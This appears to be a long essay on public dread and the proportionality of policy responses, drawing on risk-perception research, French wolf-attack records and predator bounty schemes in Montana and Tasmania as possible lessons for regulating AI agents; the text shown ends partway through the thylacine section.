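# Public dread and policy toward autonomous threats: what the campaigns against wolves and other predators suggest for AI

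## What dread is, and how to test whether a response is proportionate

An autonomous threat is a source of harm that acts on its own and that people cannot fully direct. A wolf is one because it chooses its own prey. An AI agent, a program that chooses its own steps to complete a task, is another because its developers can train and restrict it but cannot decide in advance everything it will do.

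Governments have long experience with autonomous threats, nearly all of it with animals. For centuries they paid people to kill wolves, and later thylacines (striped, dog-like marsupials that lived in Tasmania), coyotes and sharks, often through a bounty for each animal killed, usually paid on delivery of a scalp, skin or pair of ears. Officials often did not measure the harm the animals did, or check whether killing them reduced it. In the twentieth century many governments began protecting the same species, and some are now loosening that protection. AI is now a subject of legislation, and surveys show public fear of it. People easily confuse how frightening a threat is with how much a given measure against it achieves, and whether the history of predator control offers any guidance for AI depends on keeping the two separate.

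### Measuring dread

In risk research, dread is the part of perceived risk that comes from a hazard seeming uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on people. The idea grew out of an argument about nuclear power and other new technologies. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer the level of risk the public accepts from the risks it already tolerated. He compared the death rate per hour of exposure for various activities with the monetary value of their benefits. He separated activities people choose, such as skiing, from those society imposes on them, such as public electricity supply. He estimated that, for a similar benefit, people accept voluntary risks roughly a thousand times as great as involuntary ones.

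The estimate depends on Starr's assumption that society reaches an acceptable balance of benefit and risk by trial and error, so that accident statistics show what people find acceptable. But people may live with a risk because they have never heard of it or cannot avoid it.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues therefore asked people directly. In 1978 they gave members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants judged the overall risk or benefit of each item and then rated it on nine seven-point scales. Eight covered how voluntary, immediate, controllable and new the risk is, how well the people exposed to it understand it, how well scientists understand it, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. The other measured whether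 people can think about the risk calmly or feel dread "on the level of a gut reaction".

Ratings on many of these scales are correlated, so a hazard that people rate as catastrophic also tends to rate high on dread. Researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for replacing many correlated measurements with a few underlying ones, to reduce the nine scales to two factors. Slovic's 1987 article "Perception of Risk", which summarized a decade of this work, called them dread risk and unknown risk. In the later studies, dread risk covered lack of control, catastrophic and fatal consequences, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Unknown risk covered hazards that are new, delayed in their effects, hard to observe and poorly understood. Radioactive waste scored high on both factors and bicycles low on both. People dreaded handguns but found them familiar, while microwave ovens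 were unfamiliar at the time but not especially dreaded.

Of the two factors, dread mattered more. Slovic reported that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people judged it and the more they wanted it strictly regulated, whereas experts' judgments followed annual deaths much more closely. The League members ranked nuclear power first for risk among the 30 items, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

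Researchers later used the same framework in Norway, Hungary and Korea. The closest repeat of the original study is *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), which put the same 30 items to 75 American adults online in August 2013. Participants' ranking of the risks correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 ranking. The nine scales again reduced to two factors, dread and unknown risk, and dread's share of the variation in the ratings had grown from 21% to 37%. Nuclear power had become far less of an unknown, falling to tenth on that factor, but participants still gave it the highest dread rating of any item, 5.28 out of 7, compared with 1.61 for bicycles.

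One finding that matters for policy did not replicate. In 1978 people wanted the largest reductions in the risks they judged highest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was statistically significant. Handguns had the highest perceived risk on the list, yet participants on average considered the current level about acceptable. So people who rate a risk as high do not always demand action. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples were too small for exact comparison. Also, none of the 30 items is an animal, so applying the dread factor to wolves or sharks is an inference from technologies. The inference is plausible, because "uncontrollable" and "fatal" describe well what people fear in these animals.

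### How fear loses touch with probability

Dread describes which hazards frighten people, but it does not explain why a frightening hazard can draw a large response when the chance of harm is tiny. One explanation, from Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002), is that when emotions are strong, people focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little weight to how likely it is.

His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in a study that carried some chance of a bad outcome. When the outcome was a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of it and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, which is close to the expected loss. When the outcome was a painful but harmless electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10, so the payment rose by less than half while the chance of a shock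 rose 99-fold.

Sunstein then ran a more realistic test, asking 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk raised the average payment by 173% when he described the cancer plainly and by 81% when he described it in gruesome detail. The difference was in the direction he predicted but was not statistically significant. The experiment does show that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities, even when the description is dry. The evidence that emotion makes this much worse comes mostly from the shock experiment and a handful of others like it.

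Probability neglect occurs within individuals, so it doesn't explain how a whole public fixes on the same hazard. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain this starting from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, someone voices an alarm, and others who know little about the matter adopt the belief because people around them seem to hold it. Some who doubt it keep quiet to protect their reputations. The talk makes examples easier to recall, which makes the alarm more believable to the next person.

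Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a trench where a chemical company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978 Lois Gibbs, a resident, read frightening stories in the local newspaper. She went door to door, organized her neighbors and eventually appeared on national television. Officials who at first offered reassurance met fury, and questioning the early health studies became risky. President Carter declared an emergency, the authorities moved out hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law for cleaning up waste sites, at $1.6 billion over five years. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved the site a significant danger to anyone.

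Later evidence only partly supports the skeptics. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) followed 5,052 people and found 304 cancers between 1979 and 1996, about 5% fewer than expected from rates in the rest of New York State, excluding New York City. Bladder and kidney cancers were more frequent than expected, but chance could explain the difference. However, *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin and colleagues, 2011) found a statistically significant excess of premature births among children born there before the evacuation. The fear of a cancer epidemic was therefore probably wrong, though there was probably some real harm. A cascade explains how fast a belief spreads and how hard it becomes to question, but true beliefs can spread this way as easily as false ones. Kuran and Sunstein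 accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

### What a death count leaves out

Slovic instead concluded from the ratings that lay people make mistakes about numbers but have a richer idea of risk than a count of deaths, and that experts who dismiss it lose information. A single disaster that kills a thousand people can destroy a town, which a thousand scattered fatal accidents do not. A skier has agreed to the danger of skiing, but a family downwind of a chemical plant has usually not agreed to the danger it faces. It also matters whether the people who bear a risk profit from it. Catastrophe, consent and fairness are all reasons to treat two hazards with the same death toll differently, and the dread factor reflects all three.

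Sunstein accepts part of this argument, agreeing that government should make special efforts where a risk falls on the poor or is especially costly to avoid. But he denies that it explains most disagreements between experts and the public, which he attributes largely to the public knowing fewer facts and neglecting probability. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected that he had overlooked culture. They argued that people's fears follow their views of how society ought to work, so letting insulated experts decide would settle a dispute about values while presenting it as a correction of errors.

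The two claims are separable, at least in principle. Suppose someone regards an imposed death as twice as bad as a chosen one. That person should pay twice as much to avoid a 1% chance of an imposed death as to avoid a 1% chance of a chosen one, and the same doubling applies at 99%. It gives no reason to pay nearly as much to avoid a 1% chance as a 99% chance. Consent and fairness can therefore justify spending more on a dreaded hazard than its death toll alone would warrant, but they cannot justify ignoring how likely the harm is.

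Fear is itself unpleasant, and people who are afraid spend money and change their lives to feel safer. Sunstein accepts that a government may reasonably act to relieve fear if the relief is worth the cost. But there must also be evidence that the measure relieves it. He cites studies in which merely discussing a small risk made people more worried, even when most of the discussion was reassurance, so a loud public campaign could well increase fear.

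### A test of proportion

A proportionate response, then, is a measure whose prevented harm exceeds its cost plus the harm it causes. Four quantities are enough to state this:

- H is the harm the threat does in a year.
- e is the share of that harm the measure prevents, between 0 and 1.
- C is the yearly cost of the measure.
- S is its side-harm, the damage the measure itself does in a year.

The measure is proportionate when

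e × H > C + S.

This is a simple form of risk-cost-benefit analysis, which *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* describes as very likely the most used economic method for judging technological projects in the United States, and one that many philosophers and environmentalists criticize. Much of the dispute is about converting everything into one unit. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* explains how this is usually done for deaths. If workers earn on average $61 more a year (an old figure) for facing an extra 1-in-100,000 annual risk of a fatal accident, then 100,000 such workers together receive an extra $6.1 million for one expected death, and regulators use a figure of that sort as the value of preventing one. Anyone who thinks imposed or unfair deaths are worse can give them a higher value in H, provided they do it openly.

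S is the term people most easily forget. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996 and killed 230 people, the US government tightened airport security, although none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile. Kuran and Sunstein point out that more expensive and slower flights lead some travelers to drive instead, which is more dangerous, so the rules may have caused deaths.

Suppose predators in a farming district kill 200 sheep a year, each worth $150, so H is $30,000. The council proposes a bounty that would prevent 30% of these losses, or $9,000. The bounty would cost $8,000 a year, and stray traps and poison would do another $4,000 of damage to farm dogs and other animals. It fails the test because its total cost of $12,000 exceeds the harm it prevents. A councilor who compared the $30,000 of losses with the $8,000 budget would have voted for it. Guard dogs would also cost $12,000 in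 total, including $1,000 of side-harm, but they pass because they would prevent 60% of the losses, or $18,000.

The result is only as reliable as the estimate of H. If farmers report 400 dead sheep and blame predators for all of them, H doubles to $60,000, the bounty appears to prevent $18,000 in losses, and it passes the test. So it matters whether a figure counts confirmed losses or only owners' reports. A confirmed loss is a livestock death that an investigator has examined and attributed to a predator.

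Often nobody knows H, and the natural substitute is its probability-weighted average. Say there is a 90% chance that H is $30,000 and a 10% chance that it is $300,000. The expected harm is $27,000 + $30,000 = $57,000, of which the bounty prevents $17,100, so it passes the test by $5,100. More than half of the expected harm comes from the unlikely case, and if the chance of that case were below about 3.7%, the bounty would fail. It may be better to find out H first. A council that knew H would pay the bounty only in the bad case, where it gains $78,000. Since that case has a 10% chance, the expected gain is $7,800, which is $2,700 more than the council would expect from acting on the average. A survey of losses that settled the question would therefore be worth paying for if it cost less than $2,700.

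When the probabilities are unknown, Sunstein allows that people might do well to focus on the worst case. But the response to a threat has a worst case too, and considering only the threat's worst case would justify almost any response.

When harm is growing, a measure should be judged over more than one year. If H starts at $30,000 and rises by 10% a year while costs stay flat, the bounty fails the single-year test in each of the first four years and passes in the fifth. Over ten years it prevents about $143,000 of harm for $120,000, before any discount for later years. A government that waited for the bounty to pass the single-year test would have begun too late if the threat had meanwhile become harder to control, which would lower e. But a high enough assumed growth rate will justify any measure, so the growth rate needs evidence as much as H does.

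These calculations all assume that a government can undo a measure that turns out badly. Suppose the predators had been keeping down deer, and that without them deer eat $5,000 of crops a year. A mistaken year of killing costs $5,000 if the predators can return, but if hunters have shot the last of them, the loss recurs every year. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent loss of $5,000 a year is worth $5,000 ÷ 0.05 = $100,000 today. S should include this $100,000 multiplied by the probability that the loss is permanent.

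The threat's harm may also be permanent, in which case no later measure can undo the harm done while people wait for better evidence. Irreversibility therefore affects where to put the burden of proof, meaning who must produce evidence before an activity is restricted or allowed. If only the measure is irreversible, its supporters should have to show their evidence first. If only the threat's harm is irreversible, that is a reason to put the burden on those who want to leave the threat alone. If both are irreversible, neither rule is safe, and policymakers have to estimate H and e as well as they can.

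## Wolf attacks on people and wolf killing in Europe

### Counting the victims in France

Wolves have the longest record of any autonomous threat, and the fullest count of the people they attacked comes from France. France had one of Europe's largest wolf populations until the nineteenth century, and its parish priests recorded burials, sometimes with the cause of death. In *The Wolf Threat in France*, the historian Jean-Marc Moriceau (2014) reported 5,379 victims identified by September 2010. Healthy wolves that hunted people as prey attacked 2,566 of them, and rabid wolves attacked the other 2,813.

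A predatory wolf usually took one person, most often a child, and ate part of the body. In October 1749 a wolf seized seven-year-old Marie Prudent from her doorway in eastern France, and searchers found only her head, one arm and her stomach. A rabid wolf bit every person and animal it met until it died or someone killed it. Many of its victims died of rabies weeks or months later, because doctors had no effective way to prevent it before Louis Pasteur's vaccine of 1885. According to the University of Caen's *Les loups enragés*, only 1.2% to 2% of the adult wolves killed between 1797 and 1813 were rabid. But one series of rabid attacks in western France in 1714 had 244 victims.

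Moriceau began with published accounts, then wrote to the archives of all 95 departments of metropolitan France and asked genealogists across the country to report any wolf victims they came across in parish registers. The totals below are sums of his five-year figures.

| Period | Victims of predatory wolves | Per year | Victims of rabid wolves | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1571–1690 | 714 | 6 | 187 | 2 |
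| 1691–1770 | 1,425 | 18 | 1,172 | 15 |
| 1771–1820 | 326 | 7 | 1,121 | 22 |
| 1821–1890 | 31 | 0.4 | 349 | 5 |

These numbers are rough. Few registers survive from before 1667, so the first row is certainly too low. Burial records leave out people who survived a predatory attack. The rabies figures often include everyone a wolf bit, whether or not they fell ill. Later rabid attacks are also easier to find because central bounty files began with the Revolution. The count keeps growing as people search. It stood at 9,031 in March 2014 on the University of Caen's *Man and Wolf* website, which publishes the data.

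Other errors inflate the count. In *Quelques réflexions sur l'ouvrage de J-M. Moriceau* (2008), published by the French predator-protection group Ferus, Jean-Pierre Raffin objected that Moriceau praised country priests as excellent witnesses and then overruled them. Where a priest had written "unknown beast" or "wolves and dogs", Moriceau still counted a wolf attack. Raffin wanted separate lists for certain, doubtful and unidentified attackers, and thought lynxes or human murderers might explain some cases.

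That is a fair complaint about the total, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the existence of man-eating wolves, which Raffin himself accepted. Hunters sometimes found evidence in the stomachs of animals they had killed, such as a child's foot in a wolf at Chailly-en-Gâtinais in 1665. If a third of the predatory cases were mistakes, about 1,700 victims would remain.

Even so, wolves caused a small share of deaths nationally. In the worst five years, 1691 to 1695, predatory wolves had 262 known victims, or about 52 a year in a country of some 20 million people. The famine of 1693–94 killed more than a million. Moriceau writes that wolves in this period attacked children "in their hundreds every year", which is several times what his own table supports. His earlier description of the attacks in *Un problème d'environnement rural* (2010) as "statistically rare, though anthropologically intolerable"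 seems more accurate. The attacks were also very local. Nine present-day departments account for about half of all victims of predatory wolves, so a family in the Loire valley faced a far higher risk than the national average.

### The beast of Gévaudan

The most famous attacks took place in Gévaudan, a poor upland province in southern France. In the summer of 1764 something began killing people there, mainly women and children watching livestock. Over three years about a hundred people died.

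The state's response was unusually large for the time. A detachment of dragoons hunted the animal through the winter of 1764–65, and in February parishes sent thousands of villagers to flush it from the woods. Louis XV offered a reward of 6,000 livres. When the dragoons failed, the court sent professional wolf hunters from Normandy, and then François Antoine, the king's gun-bearer, who shot a very large wolf in September 1765. The court displayed the stuffed body at Versailles and considered the matter closed. Attacks resumed that December, but the king's government did little more. The attacks ended only after Jean Chastel, a local man, shot another animal in June 1767.

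Writers have proposed a hyena, a wolf-dog hybrid and a human murderer as the culprit. Moriceau argues that there must have been several wolves, because some attacks happened far apart within a short time on the same day. A critic in the Gazette des grands prédateurs (2008) complained that Moriceau treated the question as settled. In earlier episodes, the "beast" that locals reported turned out, once killed, to be a large wolf, which helps Moriceau's case.

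The Gévaudan attacks stood out for their publicity rather than their death toll. Moriceau counts 151 victims of predatory wolves across France between 1761 and 1765, the same number as between 1746 and 1750, and another 138 between 1751 and 1755. But the *Courrier d'Avignon* and foreign newspapers followed the Gévaudan hunt for months, and each failure by the king's men made the story more compelling. The episode resembles the availability cascade that Kuran and Sunstein described at Love Canal, except that in Gévaudan there was no doubt that people were dying.

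### Organised killing

Governments had been paying for dead wolves long before this. Catalonia and Murcia offered rewards in the fourteenth century, and Flanders and Brabant did by 1397. England went furthest. In 1281 Edward I commissioned Peter Corbet to destroy all the wolves in five western counties, and by about 1500 wolves had probably disappeared from the whole country. This extirpation, the loss of a species from one region while it survives elsewhere, was permanent because wolves could not walk back to an island. Nobody has a count of English victims comparable to Moriceau's, so we can't tell how many lives it saved, but protecting sheep was reason enough because the kingdom depended on wool.

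France had a standing office for killing wolves, the *louveterie*, which tradition traces to Charlemagne. Bodinier (2011), reviewing Moriceau's *L'homme contre le loup*, describes a small central staff under a Grand Wolf-Hunter, with 107 lieutenants in 1768 who organised the hunts. Villagers resented the wolf tax and the duties the office imposed on them. The crown abolished the office in 1787 to save money and because it had not been very effective. France still had between 10,000 and 20,000 wolves. The revolutionary government dropped the bounties in 1790, restored them a year later at local expense, and allowed more people to hunt, which left wolf control in disorder. Napoleon revived the office in 1804. A law of 1882 raised the bounties sharply, to 100 francs for an adult wolf and 200 for one that had attacked people, and by 1930 France had no resident wolves.

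The dates don't support the claim that this campaign ended the attacks. Predatory attacks fell steeply after 1770 and had almost stopped by the 1820s, when France still had thousands of wolves. The final extermination came sixty years later, when the main concern was livestock. Of the adult wolves on which the state paid bounties in 1883, hunters had killed only 1.1% "for attacking humans".

There is better evidence for some narrower effects. Killing the particular animals responsible often ended a local series of attacks, as in Gévaudan in 1767. The region around Paris lost most of its wolves between the late seventeenth and late eighteenth centuries, and most of the attacks recorded there date from before that decline. After wolf control fell into disorder during the Revolution, known victims of predatory wolves rose from 7 in 1791–95 to 40 in 1796–1800, and victims of rabid wolves from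 61 to 228. Some of that rise probably reflects better records, and France was also at war, so I would not put much weight on the size of the change.

### Why wolves attacked people, and how often they do now

War was one cause of wolf attacks, which peaked in the 1590s and 1650s at the end of civil wars. Witnesses believed that wolves which had fed on unburied soldiers went on to hunt living people. In 1599 no peasant would guide the Swiss traveller Thomas Platter through the forest at Chambord. They told him the wolves had eaten many corpses during the wars, according to his account as quoted on the University of Caen site.

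The ecologist John Linnell, who has led the main international reviews of wolf attacks, links predatory attacks in Europe to countryside with fragmented forest, little wild prey and many poor rural people, where wolves live on livestock and human refuse. Children in such places often herded animals alone, which put the easiest human prey near the wolves' usual food. Much of this changed in Europe as deer and boar recovered and children went to school instead of herding.

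*The Fear of Wolves* (Linnell et al., 2002) found that over the previous fifty years healthy wolves had killed four people in Europe, four in Russia and none in North America. Wolves in parts of India had killed many more, mostly children. An update by Linnell and colleagues, covering 2002 to 2020, found reliable evidence of 489 victims, 26 of whom died, according to The Wildlife Society's *Report documents wolf attacks around the world*. Rabies accounted for 77% of the victims and more than half of the deaths, and predatory attacks for 14% of the victims and about a third of the deaths. In the remaining cases, people had provoked the wolf or it was defending itself.

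Europe and North America together had 14 victims in that period, two of whom died, both in North America. Kenton Carnegie died in Saskatchewan in 2005, although some experts doubt that wolves killed him, and Candice Berner died in Alaska in 2010. In India, by contrast, officials in Bahraich, a poor farming district in Uttar Pradesh, blamed wolves for killing at least eight people in 2024, most of them children.

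By a rough calculation, wolves today have far fewer human victims relative to their numbers than wolves in eighteenth-century France did. Between 1746 and 1770, France had 571 known victims of predatory wolves, or 23 a year. If the country had 10,000 to 20,000 wolves, that is one or two victims a year for every 1,000 wolves. Europe and North America now have about 75,000 wolves and less than one victim a year, or about one a year for every 100,000 wolves. The eighteenth-century wolf numbers are guesses, but the true number would have to be about a hundred times higher to remove the difference.

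### Geist and Linnell

The Canadian zoologist Valerius Geist (2016), in *A Brief History of Human-Predator Conflicts and Potent Lessons*, thought such figures were falsely reassuring. He argued that North American biologists had watched wolves made scarce and shy by generations of trapping, poisoning and bounties, concluded that healthy wolves are harmless by nature, and then explained away the European deaths as rabies. Geist predicted that if the law fully protected wolves in settled country, they would first deplete the wild prey, then turn to livestock, then search for food around houses, and finally hunt people.

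Geist was right about the history. *The Fear of Wolves* and Moriceau's archives both contradict the claim that only rabid wolves attack, and Linnell himself complains that careful research "became boiled down to 'wolves never killed anybody'". But Geist was careless with the numbers. He cites Moriceau for more than 3,000 deaths in France before the Revolution, but Moriceau's 2007 book counted attacks rather than deaths. Over a third of those attacks were by rabid wolves, and the count continued into the twentieth century.

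The two men also agree that hungry wolves are more dangerous, but they differ over what keeps wolves away from people. Geist thinks it is mainly guns, and that protecting wolves therefore removes the safeguard. Linnell attributes it mainly to the landscape, so in his view protecting wolves can be safe where wild prey is plentiful and children are not out alone with the flocks.

Wolves returned to France in 1992 under legal protection and have since spread through much of Europe, often close to towns. They have killed many sheep, as the second step of Geist's sequence predicts, yet Linnell and colleagues found no fatal attack on people anywhere in Europe between 2002 and 2020. This favours Linnell's view but does not settle the matter. Poachers and licensed hunters still kill wolves, so the animals have not been free of persecution, and wild prey has mostly stayed abundant, so the first step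 of the sequence has not happened. An individual wolf that loses its fear of people can still be dangerous, and removing it is consistent with either view.

### Was the fear proportionate?

For a family in Gévaudan in 1765, fear of wolves was proportionate to the danger. Attacks were frequent, the victims were mostly children, and parents could not easily keep them indoors when the household depended on their herding. Hunting down the wolves responsible was also proportionate, since it could prevent most of the local harm. The safety case for exterminating wolves across a whole country was always weaker, because the national death toll was small and attacks by healthy wolves had nearly stopped before the extermination was complete. Rabies was a better reason, since fewer wolves meant fewer carriers, but after 1885 a vaccine could protect people who had been bitten.

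In Europe today, the harm wolves do to people (H in the test of proportion) is close to zero. A general cull could prevent very little of it, because hunters would be unlikely to kill the rare wolf that was going to attack someone. The European Union made such culls easier for its members to authorise when it loosened wolf protection in 2025. Fear of wolves has declined less than the danger. According to a technical report from LCIE, a network of European carnivore specialists, attacks on people are extremely rare and the media often overplay them. Where the old conditions persist, as in parts of northern India, parents still have good reason to be afraid.

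## Bounties in North America and Tasmania, 1630 to 1914

English colonists took the wolf bounty to North America. Wolves there rarely attacked people, so the argument for killing them was depredation, the killing or injuring of livestock by a wild predator. Massachusetts offered a reward in about 1630 and Virginia in about 1632, paying in tobacco. By 1895 about thirty US states had bounty laws, covering animals from wolves and bears to ground squirrels and owls.

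### How bounties work and how they fail

In *Extermination of Noxious Animals by Bounties*, an 1896 review for the US Department of Agriculture, T. S. Palmer found that bounties were seldom as cheap as they looked. The treasury paid only for dead animals, but legislatures had passed more than 300 bounty laws and spent over $3 million in 25 years. Palmer judged the method "extremely unsatisfactory and very costly in practice".

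Bounties were hard to set at the right level. Montana's act of 1879 offered so little that county treasurers recorded no payments in four years. California offered $5 per coyote from 1891, while neighboring Nevada paid 50 cents. Hunters brought California thousands of scalps, many of them widely known to come from other states and even Mexico, and the state spent $187,483 before it stopped paying.

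Clerks also had to identify the animals they paid for, and some accepted dog skins as wolf or coyote. Where one county paid for heads and another for tails, a hunter could collect two bounties on the same squirrel. In Pennsylvania, officials paid hawk and owl bounties for the heads of chickens, pheasants and cuckoos.

Bounties on genuine hawks and owls were no better value. Pennsylvania paid about $90,000 in bounties on birds of prey in a year and a half. The zoologist C. Hart Merriam estimated that hawks and owls would have killed $1,875 worth of poultry in that time, so the state paid 48 times the value of the harm it was trying to prevent. Merriam also estimated that each bird ate at least 1,000 mice a year and that each mouse would have done two cents of damage, which made the dead birds worth nearly $3.9 million to farmers. The two-cent figure is a guess, but the scheme was disproportionate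 even if the mice did no damage.

A further weakness is that bounties reward kills rather than a decline in the population. A hunter who kills the last breeding female ends his own income, so he has a reason to leave some breeding stock. Palmer recorded that some people even raised animals for the reward. Some hatched hawk and owl eggs under hens, and in Iowa coyotes were said to be more profitable to raise than sheep. Kentucky and New Mexico made claimants swear that they had not bred their wolves. Palmer gave no count of such cases, and bounty records would not show how often hunters spared females. A hunter would also have reason to spare them only if he expected no rival to shoot them.

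Officials also couldn't easily tell whether a bounty was working. New York ended its bear bounty in 1895 because hunters were claiming it for more bears every year, which might mean more bears or more hunting. Palmer concluded that no bounty had exterminated a species in any state, and he attributed the near disappearance of wolves east of the Mississippi mainly to settlement. But he accepted that bounties had slowed the increase of wolves and coyotes, and that a bounty could be a legitimate expense if several states kept it up for long enough.

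### Strychnine on the plains

The heaviest killing of wolves on the northern plains began as a fur trade. *The History of the Eradication of the Wolf in Montana* (Curnow, 1969) describes the "wolfers" who worked there each winter from about 1860. Many were steamboat hands and wagon drivers who had no other work in winter. A wolfer shot a bison every three or four miles and put strychnine in its entrails, tongue and flanks, then returned every day or two to skin whatever had died. One carcass could kill a hundred wolves, along with foxes, coyotes, badgers and the dogs of nearby Native Americans. By 1873 a pelt sold for $2.50, and a wolfer earned $1,000 to $1,500 in an average season.

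Nobody knows how many wolves died this way. Curnow suggests more than 100,000 a year between 1870 and 1877, but some shipping records are missing, and the figure is hard to reconcile with his own estimate of several hundred thousand wolves in Montana in the 1860s. Poisoning continued after the fur trade ended. According to *Values for Varmints* (Dunlap, 1984), cowboys came to regard poisoning any carcass they passed as almost a social duty, and a few states gave out free strychnine.

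Bison hunters removed the wolves' main food. In the Yellowstone River country they took 100,000 hides in the winter of 1881–82 and 45,000 the next winter, and by 1884 the herds were virtually gone. Ranchers were moving cattle onto the same grass. Wolves that had lived on bison, and on the carcasses the skinners left, began preying on calves.

### What Montana's stockmen claimed to have lost

Montana passed its first workable wolf bounty in 1883, at $1 a head. Hunters claimed the bounty on 5,450 wolves in 1884 and 2,224 in 1885. In 1887 the legislature added ground squirrels and prairie dogs, and hunters brought in about 900,000 of them within months. The alarmed governor called a special session, which repealed the whole act, including the wolf bounty.

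For the next decade the stockmen campaigned to restore the wolf bounty and then to raise it. Their best-known evidence came from a questionnaire that a state bureau sent to ranchers in 1894. Ranchers who replied reported losing an average of 22.5% of their calves, 15% of their colts and 4.5% of their grown cattle to predators. Those in Yellowstone County reported losing 51.66% of their calves.

These figures came from unconfirmed reports by owners, most of whom could not know how many animals predators had killed. On the open range of the 1880s, a rancher saw his herd three or four times a year. He counted the calves he branded in spring and the cattle he shipped in autumn, and could only guess what had happened to the rest. A cow that had died of cold or disease and then been eaten by coyotes looked the same as one killed by wolves. Ranchers kept better records after 1887, but there are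 other reasons to doubt the 1894 figures. Every county reported losing at least 2% of its calves, including counties where wolves were nearly extinct. Montana shipped 306,460 cattle in 1895, up from 167,662 in 1888, an increase that would be unlikely if predators were killing a fifth of its calves. Reports of heavy losses also died down as soon as the legislature granted a $3 bounty in 1895, then returned in 1898 when the stockmen wanted a larger one. Curnow concludes that the stockmen exaggerated deliberately.

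Weather could do far more damage than wolves. The summer of 1886 was dry and the range was overstocked. That winter, a thaw and a sudden freeze sealed the grass under ice. Reported losses ran from 4% in one sheltered valley to 90% or 95% in the Yellowstone area. These were owners' figures too, but shipments fell by almost a third the next year.

The wolf bounty may still have been worth the money. In 1888 the *River Press*, a Fort Benton newspaper, calculated that Montana had paid about $46,000 for 23,923 wolves, coyotes, bears and mountain lions. It argued that the bounty had saved $956,920, assuming each predator would have killed just one $40 animal. That assumption was generous, but the bounty would have covered its cost if only one predator in every 21 had gone on to kill a $40 cow. This is easy to believe of wolves, though less so of coyotes.

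The newspaper's sum is weak in assuming that the bounty caused the killing. More than 80% of the entries in Montana's ledgers were for fewer than five pelts, and Curnow thinks people would have killed many of these wolves anyway. If only one kill in ten was due to the bounty, each extra dead predator cost about $19, and its death had to save roughly half a cow for the bounty to break even. The sum also left out whatever else the poison killed. The losses that stockmen reported were not credible, but the bounty may well have paid for itself when judged against the real losses, whatever they were.

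Between 1883 and 1918 Montana paid $342,764 in bounties for 80,730 wolves, and about six times as much for other predators and rodents. Curnow considers a 1901 law the most effective, because it paid as much for a pup as for an adult, which led hunters to the dens. In the law's first nine months, hunters turned in 3,938 pups and 1,403 adults. They could have taken the pups and spared the mother to collect on another litter the next spring, but wolf numbers still fell. Farmers were also settling the river bottoms where wolves had their dens. Wolves were already scarce across most of the West when the federal government took over the killing in 1915.

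### The thylacine

Tasmania had no wolves, but the thylacine looked like one, and the resemblance probably harmed it. According to the University of Tasmania's *The Abject Thylacine*, people who copied an early settler's drawing of a thylacine added claws and a mountain background, and the accompanying texts soon began to mention sheep-killing.

The Van Diemen's Land Company, which ran sheep at Woolnorth, a large estate in the north-west, offered rewards for thylacines in 1830 and again in 1839. James Grant, who rented Woolnorth from 1852 to 1865, had once helped to ship live thylacines to the London Zoo. The historian Nic Haygarth writes in *James Grant turns tail, or Woolnorth tigers run rampant in the mind* that Grant, as a wool-grower, came to believe thylacines were taking "thousands" of his sheep and paid £3 for each thylacine killed. The company later gave one stockman at a time the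 job of "tigerman". Haygarth (2021) describes the tigerman as an ordinary shepherd who also kept a line of snares across a neck of land where thylacines supposedly entered the property.

In the 1880s the price of wool fell, and Tasmanian farmers gave up land they had leased from the government. Sheep owners lobbied for a public bounty on thylacines, and rural members pushed one through parliament against all the available statistics on sheep farming, according to Times Higher Education. From 1888 the government paid £1 for an adult thylacine and ten shillings for a juvenile.

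The usual count of bounties paid for thylacines in Tasmania is 2,184. Paddle (2012), in *The thylacine's last straw*, rechecked the ledgers and police records and found 2,209, at a cost of roughly £2,100. Hunters may have killed up to twice as many thylacines as they were paid for. Estimates of the population before settlement range from 2,000 to 5,000. Payments peaked at 168 in 1901 and were still at 116 in 1905, then fell to 46 in 1906 and 17 in 1908. The scheme closed in 1909 after two more payments.

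### Did thylacines kill many sheep?

Robert Paddle, a psychologist who has written the most detailed history of the thylacine, argues in *The Last Tasmanian Tiger* that most of the sheep losses were due to unsuitable land, bad management, drought and feral dogs, and that the thylacine was a scapegoat. Some settlers at the time blamed dogs rather than thylacines, and the National Museum of Australia's *Extinction of thylacine* takes the same view. But the farmers' complaints were estimates, and knowing that there were other causes does not tell us how many sheep thylacines killed.

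Biologists have tried to infer the size of the thylacine's prey from its skull, with mixed results. One early study of the skull's mechanics suggested prey smaller than the thylacine, and another suggested larger prey. Rovinsky, Evans and Adams (2021), in *Functional ecological convergence between the thylacine and small prey-focused canids*, compared the skull's shape with those of 56 other meat-eating and insect-eating mammals. The whole skull matched those of jackals and South American foxes, which mostly take prey under 45% of their own weight, but the braincase matched those of animals that hunt larger prey. Weisbecker, Pask and colleagues (2026), in *Skull morphology of the extinct Tasmanian tiger suggests unique biting style*, found no living mammal with a closely matching skull. The thylacine's head was very large for its body and its snout was long and narrow, which suggests a fast,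 snapping bite for small, quick prey.

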